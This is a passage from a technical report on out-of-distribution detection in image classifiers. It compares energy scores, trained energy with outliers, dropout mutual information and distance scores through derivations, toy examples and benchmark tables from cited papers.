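If the loss leaves the energy free, something else must explain why it separates many datasets. Part of the explanation is the way gradient descent moves the logits. On one training example, a small step raises the correct logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability $p_k$. The rise and the falls cancel exactly. To a first approximation, the energy falls in proportion to

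$$p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is positive when the correct class has the largest probability. For logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for a third class, it is 0.10 if "cat" is correct, so the energy falls. If "dog" is correct, it is −0.65 and the energy rises. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID data overall. The calculation makes this plausible once the classifier gets most of its training examples right. It doesn't show how training changes the energy of OOD inputs, because they never appear in the loss.

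The same cancellation occurs in the weights of the last layer. Plain gradient descent keeps the sum of the class weight vectors at its starting value, and adding weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. If the weights start small, the average logit therefore tends to stay near zero for both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. The loss does not constrain the shift $c(x)$, but training this way produces little of it. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately preserve the sum less exactly.

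If the average logit is exactly zero, the energy equals the average of $\log p_k$ over the classes. It then depends on how close to zero the small probabilities are, which barely affects the largest probability. In a ten-class classifier with an average logit of zero, a largest logit 7 above all the others gives a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −6.3, while one 12 above gives 1.00 and −10.8. These values are close to those of the house number and the CIFAR-10 picture, so density isn't needed to explain the difference between those two images.

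One logit can lead the others by a large margin only if the weights or the features are large. The weights are the same for every input, so only the features can make the lead differ between inputs. If familiar inputs produce larger features, their logits will spread further apart and their energy will be lower. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) found that training produces this difference in feature norm, the length of the feature vector, even when weight decay reduces the norms overall. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of most features were higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) used the feature norm alone to detect new classes and found that it worked remarkably well.

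*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) interprets such results to mean that scores based on logits detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A house number has few features that resemble a wing or an ear, so a CIFAR-10 classifier responds weakly. But a new kind of object that combines familiar features with new ones may get a low energy, because the new features don't cancel the familiar ones.

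Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can also have large features. *COSTARR* (2025) points out that the last layer gives small weights to features that matter little for a class, but an OOD input can activate those features so strongly that the logit becomes large anyway. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that some models violate the assumption that OOD inputs have smaller feature norms, and suggests that scores built on this assumption may need special training. It compared vision transformers with exactly the same architecture, so a user can't infer from the architecture alone that energy scores will work.

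### Training the energy with example outliers

Liu and colleagues also propose to train the energy directly, which removes the freedom that the cross-entropy loss leaves. They start from a finished classifier and continue training it with an added loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

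The first average is over ID training images and penalises energies above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$. The second is over example outliers and penalises energies below $m_{\text{out}}$. Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on the right side of the margin and grows with the square of the distance on the wrong side. The total loss is the cross-entropy on ID images plus 0.1 times the sum of the two averages.

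The margins in the main text of the paper appear to be swapped. It lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for $m_{\text{in}}$, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ were −5 and $m_{\text{out}}$ were −23, a network that gave every input an energy of −10 would have zero energy loss, so nothing would push the two groups apart. Appendix B lists the best $m_{\text{in}}$ as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best $m_{\text{out}}$ as −5 for both. These values make sense because they require a wide gap between the groups.

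With the values from the appendix, the CIFAR-10 picture's energy of −11.19 is 11.81 above its margin and would add a penalty of 139.5. If the house number were one of the example outliers, its energy of −7.11 would be 2.11 below its margin and would add a penalty of 4.5. For this pair, the loss would mostly lower the CIFAR-10 picture's energy.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection gathered from the web, with any images that also appear in CIFAR removed. Ten passes through the training data took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues compared trained energy with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that uses the same outliers but trains the classifier to give them equal probabilities for all classes. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 8.53% with Outlier Exposure and 3.32% with trained energy. The classifier remained about as accurate as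 before.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn the dataset because it contains offensive images. Most of the improvement over the untrained score of 33.01% must come from the outliers, since Outlier Exposure also achieves most of it. Liu and colleagues trained each energy model with only one random seed, so the five-point difference between the two methods is less certain than it looks. The improvement over the untrained score was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 was 58.10% for Outlier Exposure and 47.55% for trained energy. On one set of scene photographs, trained energy still accepted 67.23% of the images.

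### The ideal trained energy is a binary classifier

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the trained energy would be if the network minimised its loss perfectly. For an input $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that it is ID data and not a training outlier, when both are equally common. For energies between the two margins, the expected penalty at $x$ is proportional to

$$\pi(x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$$

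Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$E^*(x) = \pi(x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is certainly ID has an energy of −23, a certain outlier has −5, and an input that is equally likely to be either has −14. The energy falls steadily as $\pi$ rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal binary classifier that separates ID data from the training outliers. By the theorem, the class probabilities also match those of an ideal ordinary classifier. Both are possible because the common shift $c(x)$ can set the energy without changing the class probabilities.

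The ideal energy therefore measures whether an input is more typical of the ID data or of the outliers, not how unusual the input is. If a kind of image is very rare in the ID data but ten times rarer among the outliers, $\pi$ is 10/11 and the ideal energy is −21.4, close to the value for the most ordinary ID image. If a kind of image has no density in either group, $\pi$ is undefined and the energy depends on how the network happens to generalise.

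Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with outliers from OpenImages, a large set of photographs. The table shows some of their FPR95 figures, with softmax confidence as the score for the ordinary classifier.

| ID set, OOD set | Ordinary classifier | Trained energy | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 47.87% | 10.39% | 9.58% |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA (faces) | 76.00% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
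| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 65.60% | 54.05% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.50% | 39.48% | 47.36% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.55% | 92.76% | 84.64% |

Trained energy greatly improved detection on faces and house numbers, neither of which was used as outlier data. On the other CIFAR dataset, it did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. Images from the two CIFAR datasets are similar in size and style, so the network may have learned to treat any image in this style as in-distribution. The theorem makes this failure easy to understand, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause, because it describes a perfect solution and a real network may be far from it.

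Outlier Exposure did better than trained energy on the near sets in the table. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal score combines $\pi$ with the classifier's confidence in its label, so the score doesn't rely entirely on the outliers. Outlier Exposure also had the lower average FPR95 on both ID sets, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found. But the energy model was a finished classifier trained with outliers for only ten more epochs, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the methods that use outliers perform similarly.

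Suitable outliers may also be hard to find. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that medical and industrial images differ greatly from public datasets, and that collected outliers often contain ID images that someone has to filter out. They replace outliers with transformed ID images, such as rotated images or images reduced to their edges, and train the network to give these higher energy than the originals. They report results that match or beat those of leading methods. However, the transformed images still show known classes, so a detector trained this way may flag members of those classes that merely look different.

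### Models trained to represent density

The density interpretation becomes meaningful if training includes the density. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed this before Liu and colleagues published their energy score. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) uses an ordinary classifier's logits to define a joint density of inputs and labels:

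$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

The logarithm of the joint density $p(x, y)$ is the sum of $\log p(y \mid x)$, which cross-entropy training already improves, and $\log p(x)$, which depends on the energy. Training on both terms removes the freedom to shift the logits by a different constant for each input. The logits can still shift by one constant shared by all inputs, but this doesn't change how the energy ranks the inputs.

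Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is an integral over every possible image and even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ can be estimated without computing $Z$. One part of it lowers the energy of training images, and the other raises the energy of images drawn from the model's current density. The training program draws these images by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly changes the pixels of a starting image in the direction of lower energy and adds a little noise at each step. This is exact only with infinitely many infinitely small steps. The program takes a limited number of steps for every training update, so the samples are only approximate, and the process is still slow.

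In *JEM++*, Yang and Ji later changed the training procedure and the network to improve accuracy, stability and speed. One of their changes keeps each new sample close to the one from the previous step. *EGC Image Generation and Classification via a Diffusion Energy Based Model* (2023) adds noise to the training images, a technique from diffusion models, which learn to remove it. The noise spreads the training data into regions that would otherwise contain almost none, which makes training more stable.

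Training for density has not made density a good OOD score. Liu and colleagues list these AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's density score was worse than the same model's softmax confidence on all three sets, and worse than the energy of a classifier that had no density training. If energy worked because it tracks density, density training should have improved it. JEM's density is only an approximation, so the comparison doesn't completely refute this idea, but it makes the explanation based on feature size more convincing. Similarly, Elflein tested tabular data and images and found that, on most datasets, plain energy-based models did not detect OOD inputs better than other density estimators.

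### Changes to the score since 2025

Recent work modifies the energy score or uses it as one component of a larger detector. One open problem is how to count the logits below the largest. Raising the second logit in the cat, dog and truck example from 2 to 3 changes the energy from −4.14 to −4.33, which makes the input look more familiar, but lowers the softmax confidence from 0.87 to 0.72, which makes it look less familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that treating higher values of the lower logits as a sign of unfamiliarity, as softmax confidence does, worked better for a ResNet-50d, while treating them as a sign of familiarity, as energy does, worked better for a MobileNetV3. The paper's method therefore selects which logits to include for each model.

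*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that out-of-distribution inputs often have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the other classes. The higher logits would lower the energy, partly offsetting the effect of the lower maximum. The paper proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not LogitGap or the cross-entropy loss, so LogitGap doesn't depend on an offset that training leaves unconstrained.

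Another problem is that some classes have larger logits than others for nearly all inputs. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on ID inputs before computing the energy, then combines the result with two other signals, one of which tests whether predictions stay consistent when the image is transformed. The subtraction uses the same averages for every image, so it removes constant differences between classes but not a shift $c(x)$ that varies from input to input.

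Changing the score's formula can't recover information that never reaches the logits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a limit for cases where the features of out-of-distribution inputs differ from those of familiar inputs mostly in directions that barely affect the logits. The energy can't change by more than the length of the change in the logit vector, so the two groups must have nearly the same energies. A similar bound applies to softmax confidence. A network could represent an unfamiliar texture clearly in its features and still give it an ordinary energy, because no known class depends on that texture.

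## What each score sees and what it discards

Mutual information (MI) and energy both start from the logits. Suppose a classifier with $K$ classes runs $T$ dropout passes on one input. Let $f_{tk}$ be the logit of class $k$ in pass $t$, $p_{tk}$ its probability and $E_t$ the energy of that pass. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_{tk} = f_{tk} + E_t$$

Mutual information (MI) depends only on the softmax probabilities. The log-probability of a class is its logit plus the energy, so the same probabilities can come with different energies.

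### Shifting all the logits

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit lowers the energy by $c$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doing this in every pass therefore leaves MI unchanged too.

For example, logits of (6, 0) and (2, −4) both give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002, but their energies are −6.00 and −2.00. MI is 0.676 both for an input with passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6) and for one with passes of (2, −4) and (−4, 2). If the constant added to the logits differs between passes, MI still stays the same, and the energy averaged over passes falls by the average of the constants. This argument is derived here from the softmax formula, not taken from a paper.

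Averaging the formula over the classes shows how much information the probabilities lose:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_{tk} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_{tk}$$

The first term depends only on the probabilities, and the second is the average logit, so the average logit is the only information in a pass's energy that is not already in its probabilities. If training keeps the average logit near zero for all inputs, as small starting weights and weight decay tend to do, the energy is little more than a different function of the same probabilities and adds almost no new information about that pass.

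That difference can still matter. In the earlier ten-class example with leads of 7 and 12, softmax confidence was nearly the same but the energies were far apart.

MI does change when the constants added to the logits differ between classes. For example, adding 6 to the first class's logit changes two passes from (6, 0) and (0, 6) to (12, 0) and (6, 6), which lowers MI from 0.676 to 0.216. So the persistent class offsets that *TriScore* removes before computing the energy can also distort MI.

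Average energy, by contrast, measures how large the logits are overall but not whether the passes favour the same class. Swapping the logits of two classes within one pass doesn't change the sum of the exponentials, so the energy stays the same. Two passes with logits (6, 0) and (6, 0) have the same average energy, −6.00, as two passes with logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), although MI is 0 for the first pair and 0.676 for the second.

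### Averaging the logits or the energies

A detector can also average the logits over the passes and then compute one energy. For passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6), the averaged logits are (3, 3) and their energy is −3.69, whereas averaging the energies of the two passes gives −6.00. For two passes of (6, 0), both methods give −6.00. The difference between the two results therefore responds to disagreement between passes.

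This energy gap is exactly a mean KL divergence. Let $\bar f_k$ be the average logit of class $k$ over the passes, and let $\tilde p$ be the softmax of these averages. The formula at the start of the section also holds for the averaged logits:

$$\log \tilde p_k = \bar f_k + E(\bar f)$$

Now average the same formula over the passes and subtract it. The average logits cancel, leaving

$$\log \tilde p_k - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_{tk} = E(\bar f) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t E_t$$

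The right side is the same for every class. Multiplying both sides by $\tilde p_k$ and summing over the classes therefore leaves it unchanged, because the $\tilde p_k$ sum to 1. The left side becomes a mean KL divergence:

$$E(\bar f) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t E_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p_t)$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if all passes give the same probabilities. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the gap nor MI.

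The identity isn't new. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derived the left side as Bregman information, a generalised variance of the logits, but didn't call it an energy difference. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derived the right side as the diversity of an ensemble. They also note that averaging logits is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1. The short proof above and the interpretation as a difference between two energy scores are worked out here.

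The gap is also a difference in training loss. If class $k$ is the correct label, the cross-entropy of the averaged logits is lower than the average cross-entropy of the passes by exactly the gap, as the second-to-last equation shows. For passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6), the average loss is 3.00 and the loss of the averaged logits is 0.69, whichever label is correct. Wood and colleagues warn that more diversity doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because the individual predictions may have become worse at the same time.

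With dropout only before the last layer, the ordinary pass already gives the averaged logits, because dropout's rescaling preserves each feature's average and the logits are linear in the features. Averaged over all masks, then,

$$\text{ordinary energy} = \text{average energy} + \text{gap}$$

The derivation here also shows that the usual one-pass energy score contains some information about dropout disagreement, without any dropout passes. With dropout in earlier layers, the relation is only approximate, because the layers between the dropout and the logits are not linear.

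Gruber and Buettner used the gap to reject images corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes, but they estimated it from deep ensembles and from altered copies of each image, not from dropout. On severely corrupted images, they could restore the classifier's normal accuracy with a threshold that rejected about 7% of clean images, compared with about 14% when they used softmax confidence. This is evidence about predicting errors more than about detecting new classes.

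Their simulations also suggest a weakness. They trained neural networks on many samples of a toy dataset and found that the gap was high along the boundary between the classes and grew along this boundary outside the data. An OOD input far from the boundary could therefore have a low gap. Estimates of the gap from a limited number of passes are also too low on average, as they are for MI. If half of the masks give (6, 0) and half give (0, 6), the exact gap is 2.31, but two random passes give 1.15 on average.

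### Small differences between passes

MI and the gap agree when the passes differ only slightly. Let $p$ be the probabilities from the averaged logits, and $C$ the covariance matrix of the logits across passes. Then both are approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,C\Big]$$

$\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $M$ denotes $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and $\delta_t$ denotes the logits of pass $t$ minus the averaged logits.

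For the gap, expand minus the energy to second order around the averaged logits:

$$-E_t \approx -E(\bar f) + p^\top \delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_t^\top M \delta_t$$

The differences $\delta_t$ average to zero over the passes, so the middle term disappears. The last term averages to $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(MC)$, which is the gap.

For MI, the probabilities of a pass differ from the average by about $M\delta_t$. Substituting this into the earlier approximation of MI by the variance of the probabilities gives

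$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t \delta_t^\top M\, \mathrm{diag}(p)^{-1} M\, \delta_t$$

Multiplying out the matrices gives $M\,\mathrm{diag}(p)^{-1}M = M$, so MI has the same limit as the gap.

The trace is easier to interpret when written with the differences between logits:

$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k<l} p_k\, p_l\, \mathrm{Var}(f_k - f_l)$$

With last-layer dropout, the variance is the one derived earlier from the weights, the features and the drop rate. MI multiplies this variance by $p_k p_l$. For two classes, this factor is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0099 when one is 0.99, so the same variation in the logits gives about 1/25 as much MI in the second case.

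In *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) derived a formula closely related to the trace formula, with the same matrix $M$. Their version is an approximate upper bound on MI for a Gaussian posterior over the weights, and they did not analyse the size of its errors. This report derives the trace formula for the logits of dropout passes.

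Smith and Gal had earlier used a different expansion to explain why the variance of the probabilities can stand in for MI. Their expansion doesn't divide each class's variance by that class's average probability, so it gives 0.020 both for passes of 0.4 and 0.6 and for passes of 0.8 and 1.0. The second pair has nearly four times the MI of the first.

The next table compares the trace formula with the exact values. The last two rows use the earlier classifier with two features and four equally likely masks.

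| Passes | Half the trace | Energy gap | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0) | 0.00393 | 0.00393 | 0.00392 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 4.50 | 2.31 | 0.676 |
| Four masks, contributions 3 and 2 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.186 |
| Four masks, contributions 3 and −2 | 1.28 | 0.897 | 0.382 |

In the top row, the three numbers are nearly equal. In the other rows, the logits vary too much for the approximation to be accurate. The approximation is too high when the passes strongly support different classes. With contributions of 3 and 2, it is too low because it uses the average prediction, which is confident, and doesn't account for how uncertain the prediction becomes when the mask removes both features.

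### Large differences between passes

MI and the gap differ because they take the KL divergence in opposite directions and use different averages. MI is the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the probabilities, while the gap is the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p_t)$, where $\tilde p$ is the softmax of the mean logits.

The two averages can be quite different. If three passes give logits of (6, 0) and one gives (0, 6), averaging the probabilities gives the first class 0.75, while averaging the logits gives (4.5, 1.5) and a probability of 0.95. Wood and colleagues cite evidence that averaging logits can produce better or worse predictions than averaging probabilities, so neither method is better in general.

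The gap has no upper limit, and it becomes large when a pass gives almost no probability to a class that is plausible under the averaged logits. With passes of (12, 0) and (0, 12), it rises from 2.31 to 5.31, while MI barely changes. MI can also exceed the gap, as in the row with contributions of 3 and 2. Most of the disagreement there comes from one undecided pass among confident ones, which MI weights more heavily than the gap does.

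The gap is also related to the reverse mutual information that Schweighofer and colleagues add to MI to get their pairwise measure. Reverse mutual information compares the passes with $\bar p$ instead of $\tilde p$, and exceeds the gap by $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)$. For passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6), $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$ are both 50/50, so the gap equals the reverse mutual information.

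### The size of the features

We can see how feature size affects the scores by multiplying an input's feature vector by a positive number $s$, which keeps its direction fixed. If dropout acts only on the last layer's input and that layer has no bias terms, this multiplies every logit in every pass by $s$. We also assume that the logits in each pass average to zero over the classes. The argument that follows is derived in this report.

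If a pass has logits $g_k$ at $s = 1$, its energy at any other size is

$$E(s) = -\log \sum_k e^{s g_k}$$

At $s = 0$ the energy is $-\ln K$, which is −2.30 for ten classes and −6.91 for a thousand. Its slope is minus the average of the $g_k$, weighted by the class probabilities at that $s$. The slope starts at zero, because all classes then have equal weight and the logits average to zero. Unless all the logits are equal, the larger ones get more weight as $s$ grows, so the slope becomes more negative and the energy keeps falling.

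MI behaves differently. At $s = 0$, every pass gives all classes the same probability, so MI is zero. As $s$ becomes very large, each pass gives nearly all its probability to one class, which amounts to a vote. Expected entropy then tends to zero, and MI tends to the entropy of the votes. (A mask that removes every feature is an exception, because its logits are equal at any size.)

As a toy example, suppose that three quarters of the passes have logits of $(3s, -3s)$ and one quarter have $(-3s, 3s)$.

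| Feature size $s$ | Average energy | Ordinary energy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.74 | −0.70 | 0.032 |
| 0.25 | −0.95 | −0.76 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | −1.55 | −0.95 | 0.396 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −1.55 | 0.546 |
| 2 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.562 |

The votes are the same in every row with nonzero features, but MI depends heavily on the feature size. As the features grow, MI approaches 0.562, the entropy of a three-to-one vote. When the features are small, both MI and the fall in average energy are proportional to $s^2$. Shrinking the features lowers MI but raises energy. Since a high value of either score flags an input, shrinking makes energy more likely to flag it and MI less likely to.

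MI can rise and then fall towards its limit as the features get stronger. Suppose three quarters of the passes have logits of $(3s, -3s)$ and the rest have $(0.5s, -0.5s)$. All of them favour the first class, so the entropy of the votes, which is MI's limit as $s$ grows, is zero. MI is 0.006 at $s = 0.1$, rises to 0.093 at $s = 1$ and falls almost to zero at $s = 10$. A low MI can therefore mean that the features are too weak for any pass to be confident, or that the features are strong and the passes agree.

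MI plus expected entropy can't exceed $\ln K$, so when every pass spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, MI must be small. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the same explanation for poor results with the MI of deep ensembles on ImageNet images. Those ensembles contain separately trained networks, so the results don't measure dropout, but the limit applies to any set of predictions.

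Adding constants to the logits changes the starting energy, but MI stays near zero when the features are near zero, because every pass gives roughly the probabilities that the constants alone produce. Real OOD inputs may differ from familiar ones in the direction of their features as well as the size, and a change of direction can raise or lower either score. But if an input differs mainly by having small features, as earlier evidence suggests many OOD inputs do, energy can flag it while MI stays near zero.

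### The four combinations

The toy inputs below produce every combination of high and low scores. Each has two classes, two passes and logits that average to zero in each pass, so none of the differences comes from an arbitrary shift in the logits. High means above 0.3 for MI and above −4 for average energy. Finding out how often real inputs produce each combination requires tests on data.

| | Low average energy | High average energy |
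|---|---|---|
| **Low MI** | (6, −6) and (6, −6): MI 0, energy −6.00 | (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, −0.4): MI 0.004, energy −0.82 |
| **High MI** | (6, −6) and (−6, 6): MI 0.693, energy −6.00 | (3, −3) and (−3, 3): MI 0.676, energy −3.00 |

The bottom-left input has low energy only because energy is averaged across the dropout passes. Its averaged logits are (0, 0), so with last-layer dropout its ordinary energy would be −0.69, which would also raise an alarm. With more classes, ordinary energy can stay low despite strong disagreement. For example, two passes with logits (8, 0, −8) and (0, 8, −8) have an MI of 0.690, but their averaged logits, (4, 4, −8), have an energy of −4.69.

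## Dropout, energy and distance scores compared

Tests of MI and energy on real images are hard to interpret because researchers often change the network along with the score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compares energy with MI from dropout passes. Other studies take MI from deep ensembles or variational networks, so their MI results may not hold for dropout. Most of these studies also test a third type of score, the distance between an input's features and those of the training images.

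### Distance scores

A classifier turns an input into a feature vector $h$ before its last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from $h$ to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much familiar features vary:

$$d(h) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes the variation around those means. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little around their class means. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature has a score of 1, and a point 2 units away along the second has a score of 16.

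The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th nearest training image. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the detector must store the training features. Ray uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors but not their lengths. Energy depends strongly on feature length, so the two scores use largely different information from the same features.

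Mukhoti and colleagues use a related score, the feature density. They fit a separate Gaussian to each class, add up the densities weighted by class frequency, and flag inputs where the sum is low.

Distance scores need one run over the training set to collect features, then one ordinary forward pass per input. Unlike energy, they can respond to an unfamiliar texture that hardly affects the logits. They fail when the network gives an out-of-distribution image nearly the same features as a known class, a problem called feature collapse.

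### Dropout MI against energy on CIFAR-10

Ray trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. One had dropout with a rate of 0.5 before its last layer, and its MI came from 20 passes. The energy and distance scores came from a separate network without dropout. The OOD sets were 21,032 house numbers from SVHN, about 5,000 images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and 5,000 images of Gaussian noise. These were the AUROCs:

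| Score | Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Ordinary | 85.9% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| Energy | Ordinary | 83.8% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Ordinary | 60.7% | 57.5% | 85.6% | 67.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | Ordinary | 85.0% | 84.9% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| MI | Dropout | 87.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Variance of class probabilities | Deep ensemble of five | 87.7% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 88.3% |

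Energy had a higher average than MI only because of the noise images. On the two sets of photographs, MI averaged 85.7% and energy 84.6%, and MI was also slightly ahead of the nearest-neighbour score. Noise is the least realistic of the three tests, and its result may depend on which layers have dropout. Abdelzad and colleagues kept dropout active in every layer that had it, and MI from their networks separated noise from CIFAR images almost perfectly.

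A bigger problem is that the two networks weren't equally accurate. The dropout network classified 93.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the ordinary network only 87.1%. Ray describes the same training procedure for both, so the six-point gap is surprising. Training ended once validation loss had gone ten epochs without improving, and the ordinary network may have stopped too early. The five networks in the ensemble had the same architecture as the ordinary one, and together they reached 95.3%. A more accurate network may well have better features for detection too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

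Energy was also a weak baseline for SVHN. On the same ordinary network, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 85.9% and energy 83.8%, so switching from energy to softmax confidence accounts for more than half of MI's 3.8-point lead without any dropout. The remaining 1.6 points could come from the dropout passes or from the dropout network's higher accuracy. Computing softmax confidence and energy on the dropout network with dropout switched off would help separate these explanations.

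Apart from the ensemble, each network in the table was trained with a single random seed. Ray repeated the training of one version of a newly proposed detector, and its average AUROC varied by ±0.85 points over five seeds. If the other networks vary as much, the 0.7-point difference between MI and energy could easily be due to chance.

### Dropout with more classes

In a much larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested about twenty scores, including energy, softmax confidence and several distance scores. They also computed dropout versions from 50 passes. They don't list MI among the scores, so the comparison apparently tests whether dropout improves other scores, not whether disagreement is a good score itself.

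They measured performance with the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. For every threshold, this curve shows how often the system accepts an input and gets it wrong, so a lower area is better. For each pair of training and OOD sets, they list the best result with dropout and the best without it. The effect of dropout depended on the training set:

| Training set | OOD sets on which the best dropout result was better |
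|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into superclasses | 4 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4 of 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 8 of 8 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that dropout becomes more useful as the number of classes grows, because it captures epistemic uncertainty that matters more in complex tasks. The counts fit this trend, but four training sets are too few to establish it, and Tiny ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in more than its number of classes. The improvements on Tiny ImageNet were small, between 1.2% and 3.3% of the AUGRC.

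The explanation based on epistemic uncertainty is even less certain. Each entry is the best of many combinations of score and training method, so the best combination with dropout may differ from the best without it in several ways. Dropout also reduced the AUGRC on ordinary Tiny ImageNet test images by 5.9%, more than on any of the OOD sets. Averaging the passes may have produced better predictions, which would improve the results even if the disagreement between passes contained no information about whether an input was OOD.

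### MI and energy from the same ensemble

Xia and Bouganis avoided the main confound in Ray's test by computing all their scores from the same networks. They trained five ResNet-50s on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Their nine OOD sets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table shows averages over these sets, and the single-network scores are also averaged over the five networks.

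| Score | Source | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Single network | 66.6% | 84.5% |
| Entropy | Single network | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Energy | Single network | 47.7% | 88.6% |
| MI | Deep ensemble | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Predictive entropy | Deep ensemble | 58.0% | 88.2% |
| Expected entropy | Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 88.1% |
| Average energy | Deep ensemble | 43.4% | 90.2% |

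The paper's definition of FPR95 doesn't name the positive class, so these values are best compared only with one another. MI from five networks did worse than the softmax confidence of a single network. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, MI had an FPR95 of 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for the entropy of a single network and 40.1% for average energy.

Xia and Bouganis explain this through expected entropy. Foreign images usually made every network uncertain, which left little room for confident disagreement. (One sentence in the paper describes expected entropy as lower on OOD data, but both the argument and the results require it to be higher.)

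For example, suppose two networks each spread their probability for a foreign image evenly over 50 of the 200 classes, with 40 classes in common. Expected entropy is 3.91 nats and predictive entropy is 4.05, so MI is only 0.14. Now suppose the networks are each certain of the breed of dog in a familiar image, but disagree on which breed it is. Expected entropy is zero, so predictive entropy and MI are both 0.69. Both entropies correctly rank the foreign image as more unusual, but MI ranks the familiar image higher.

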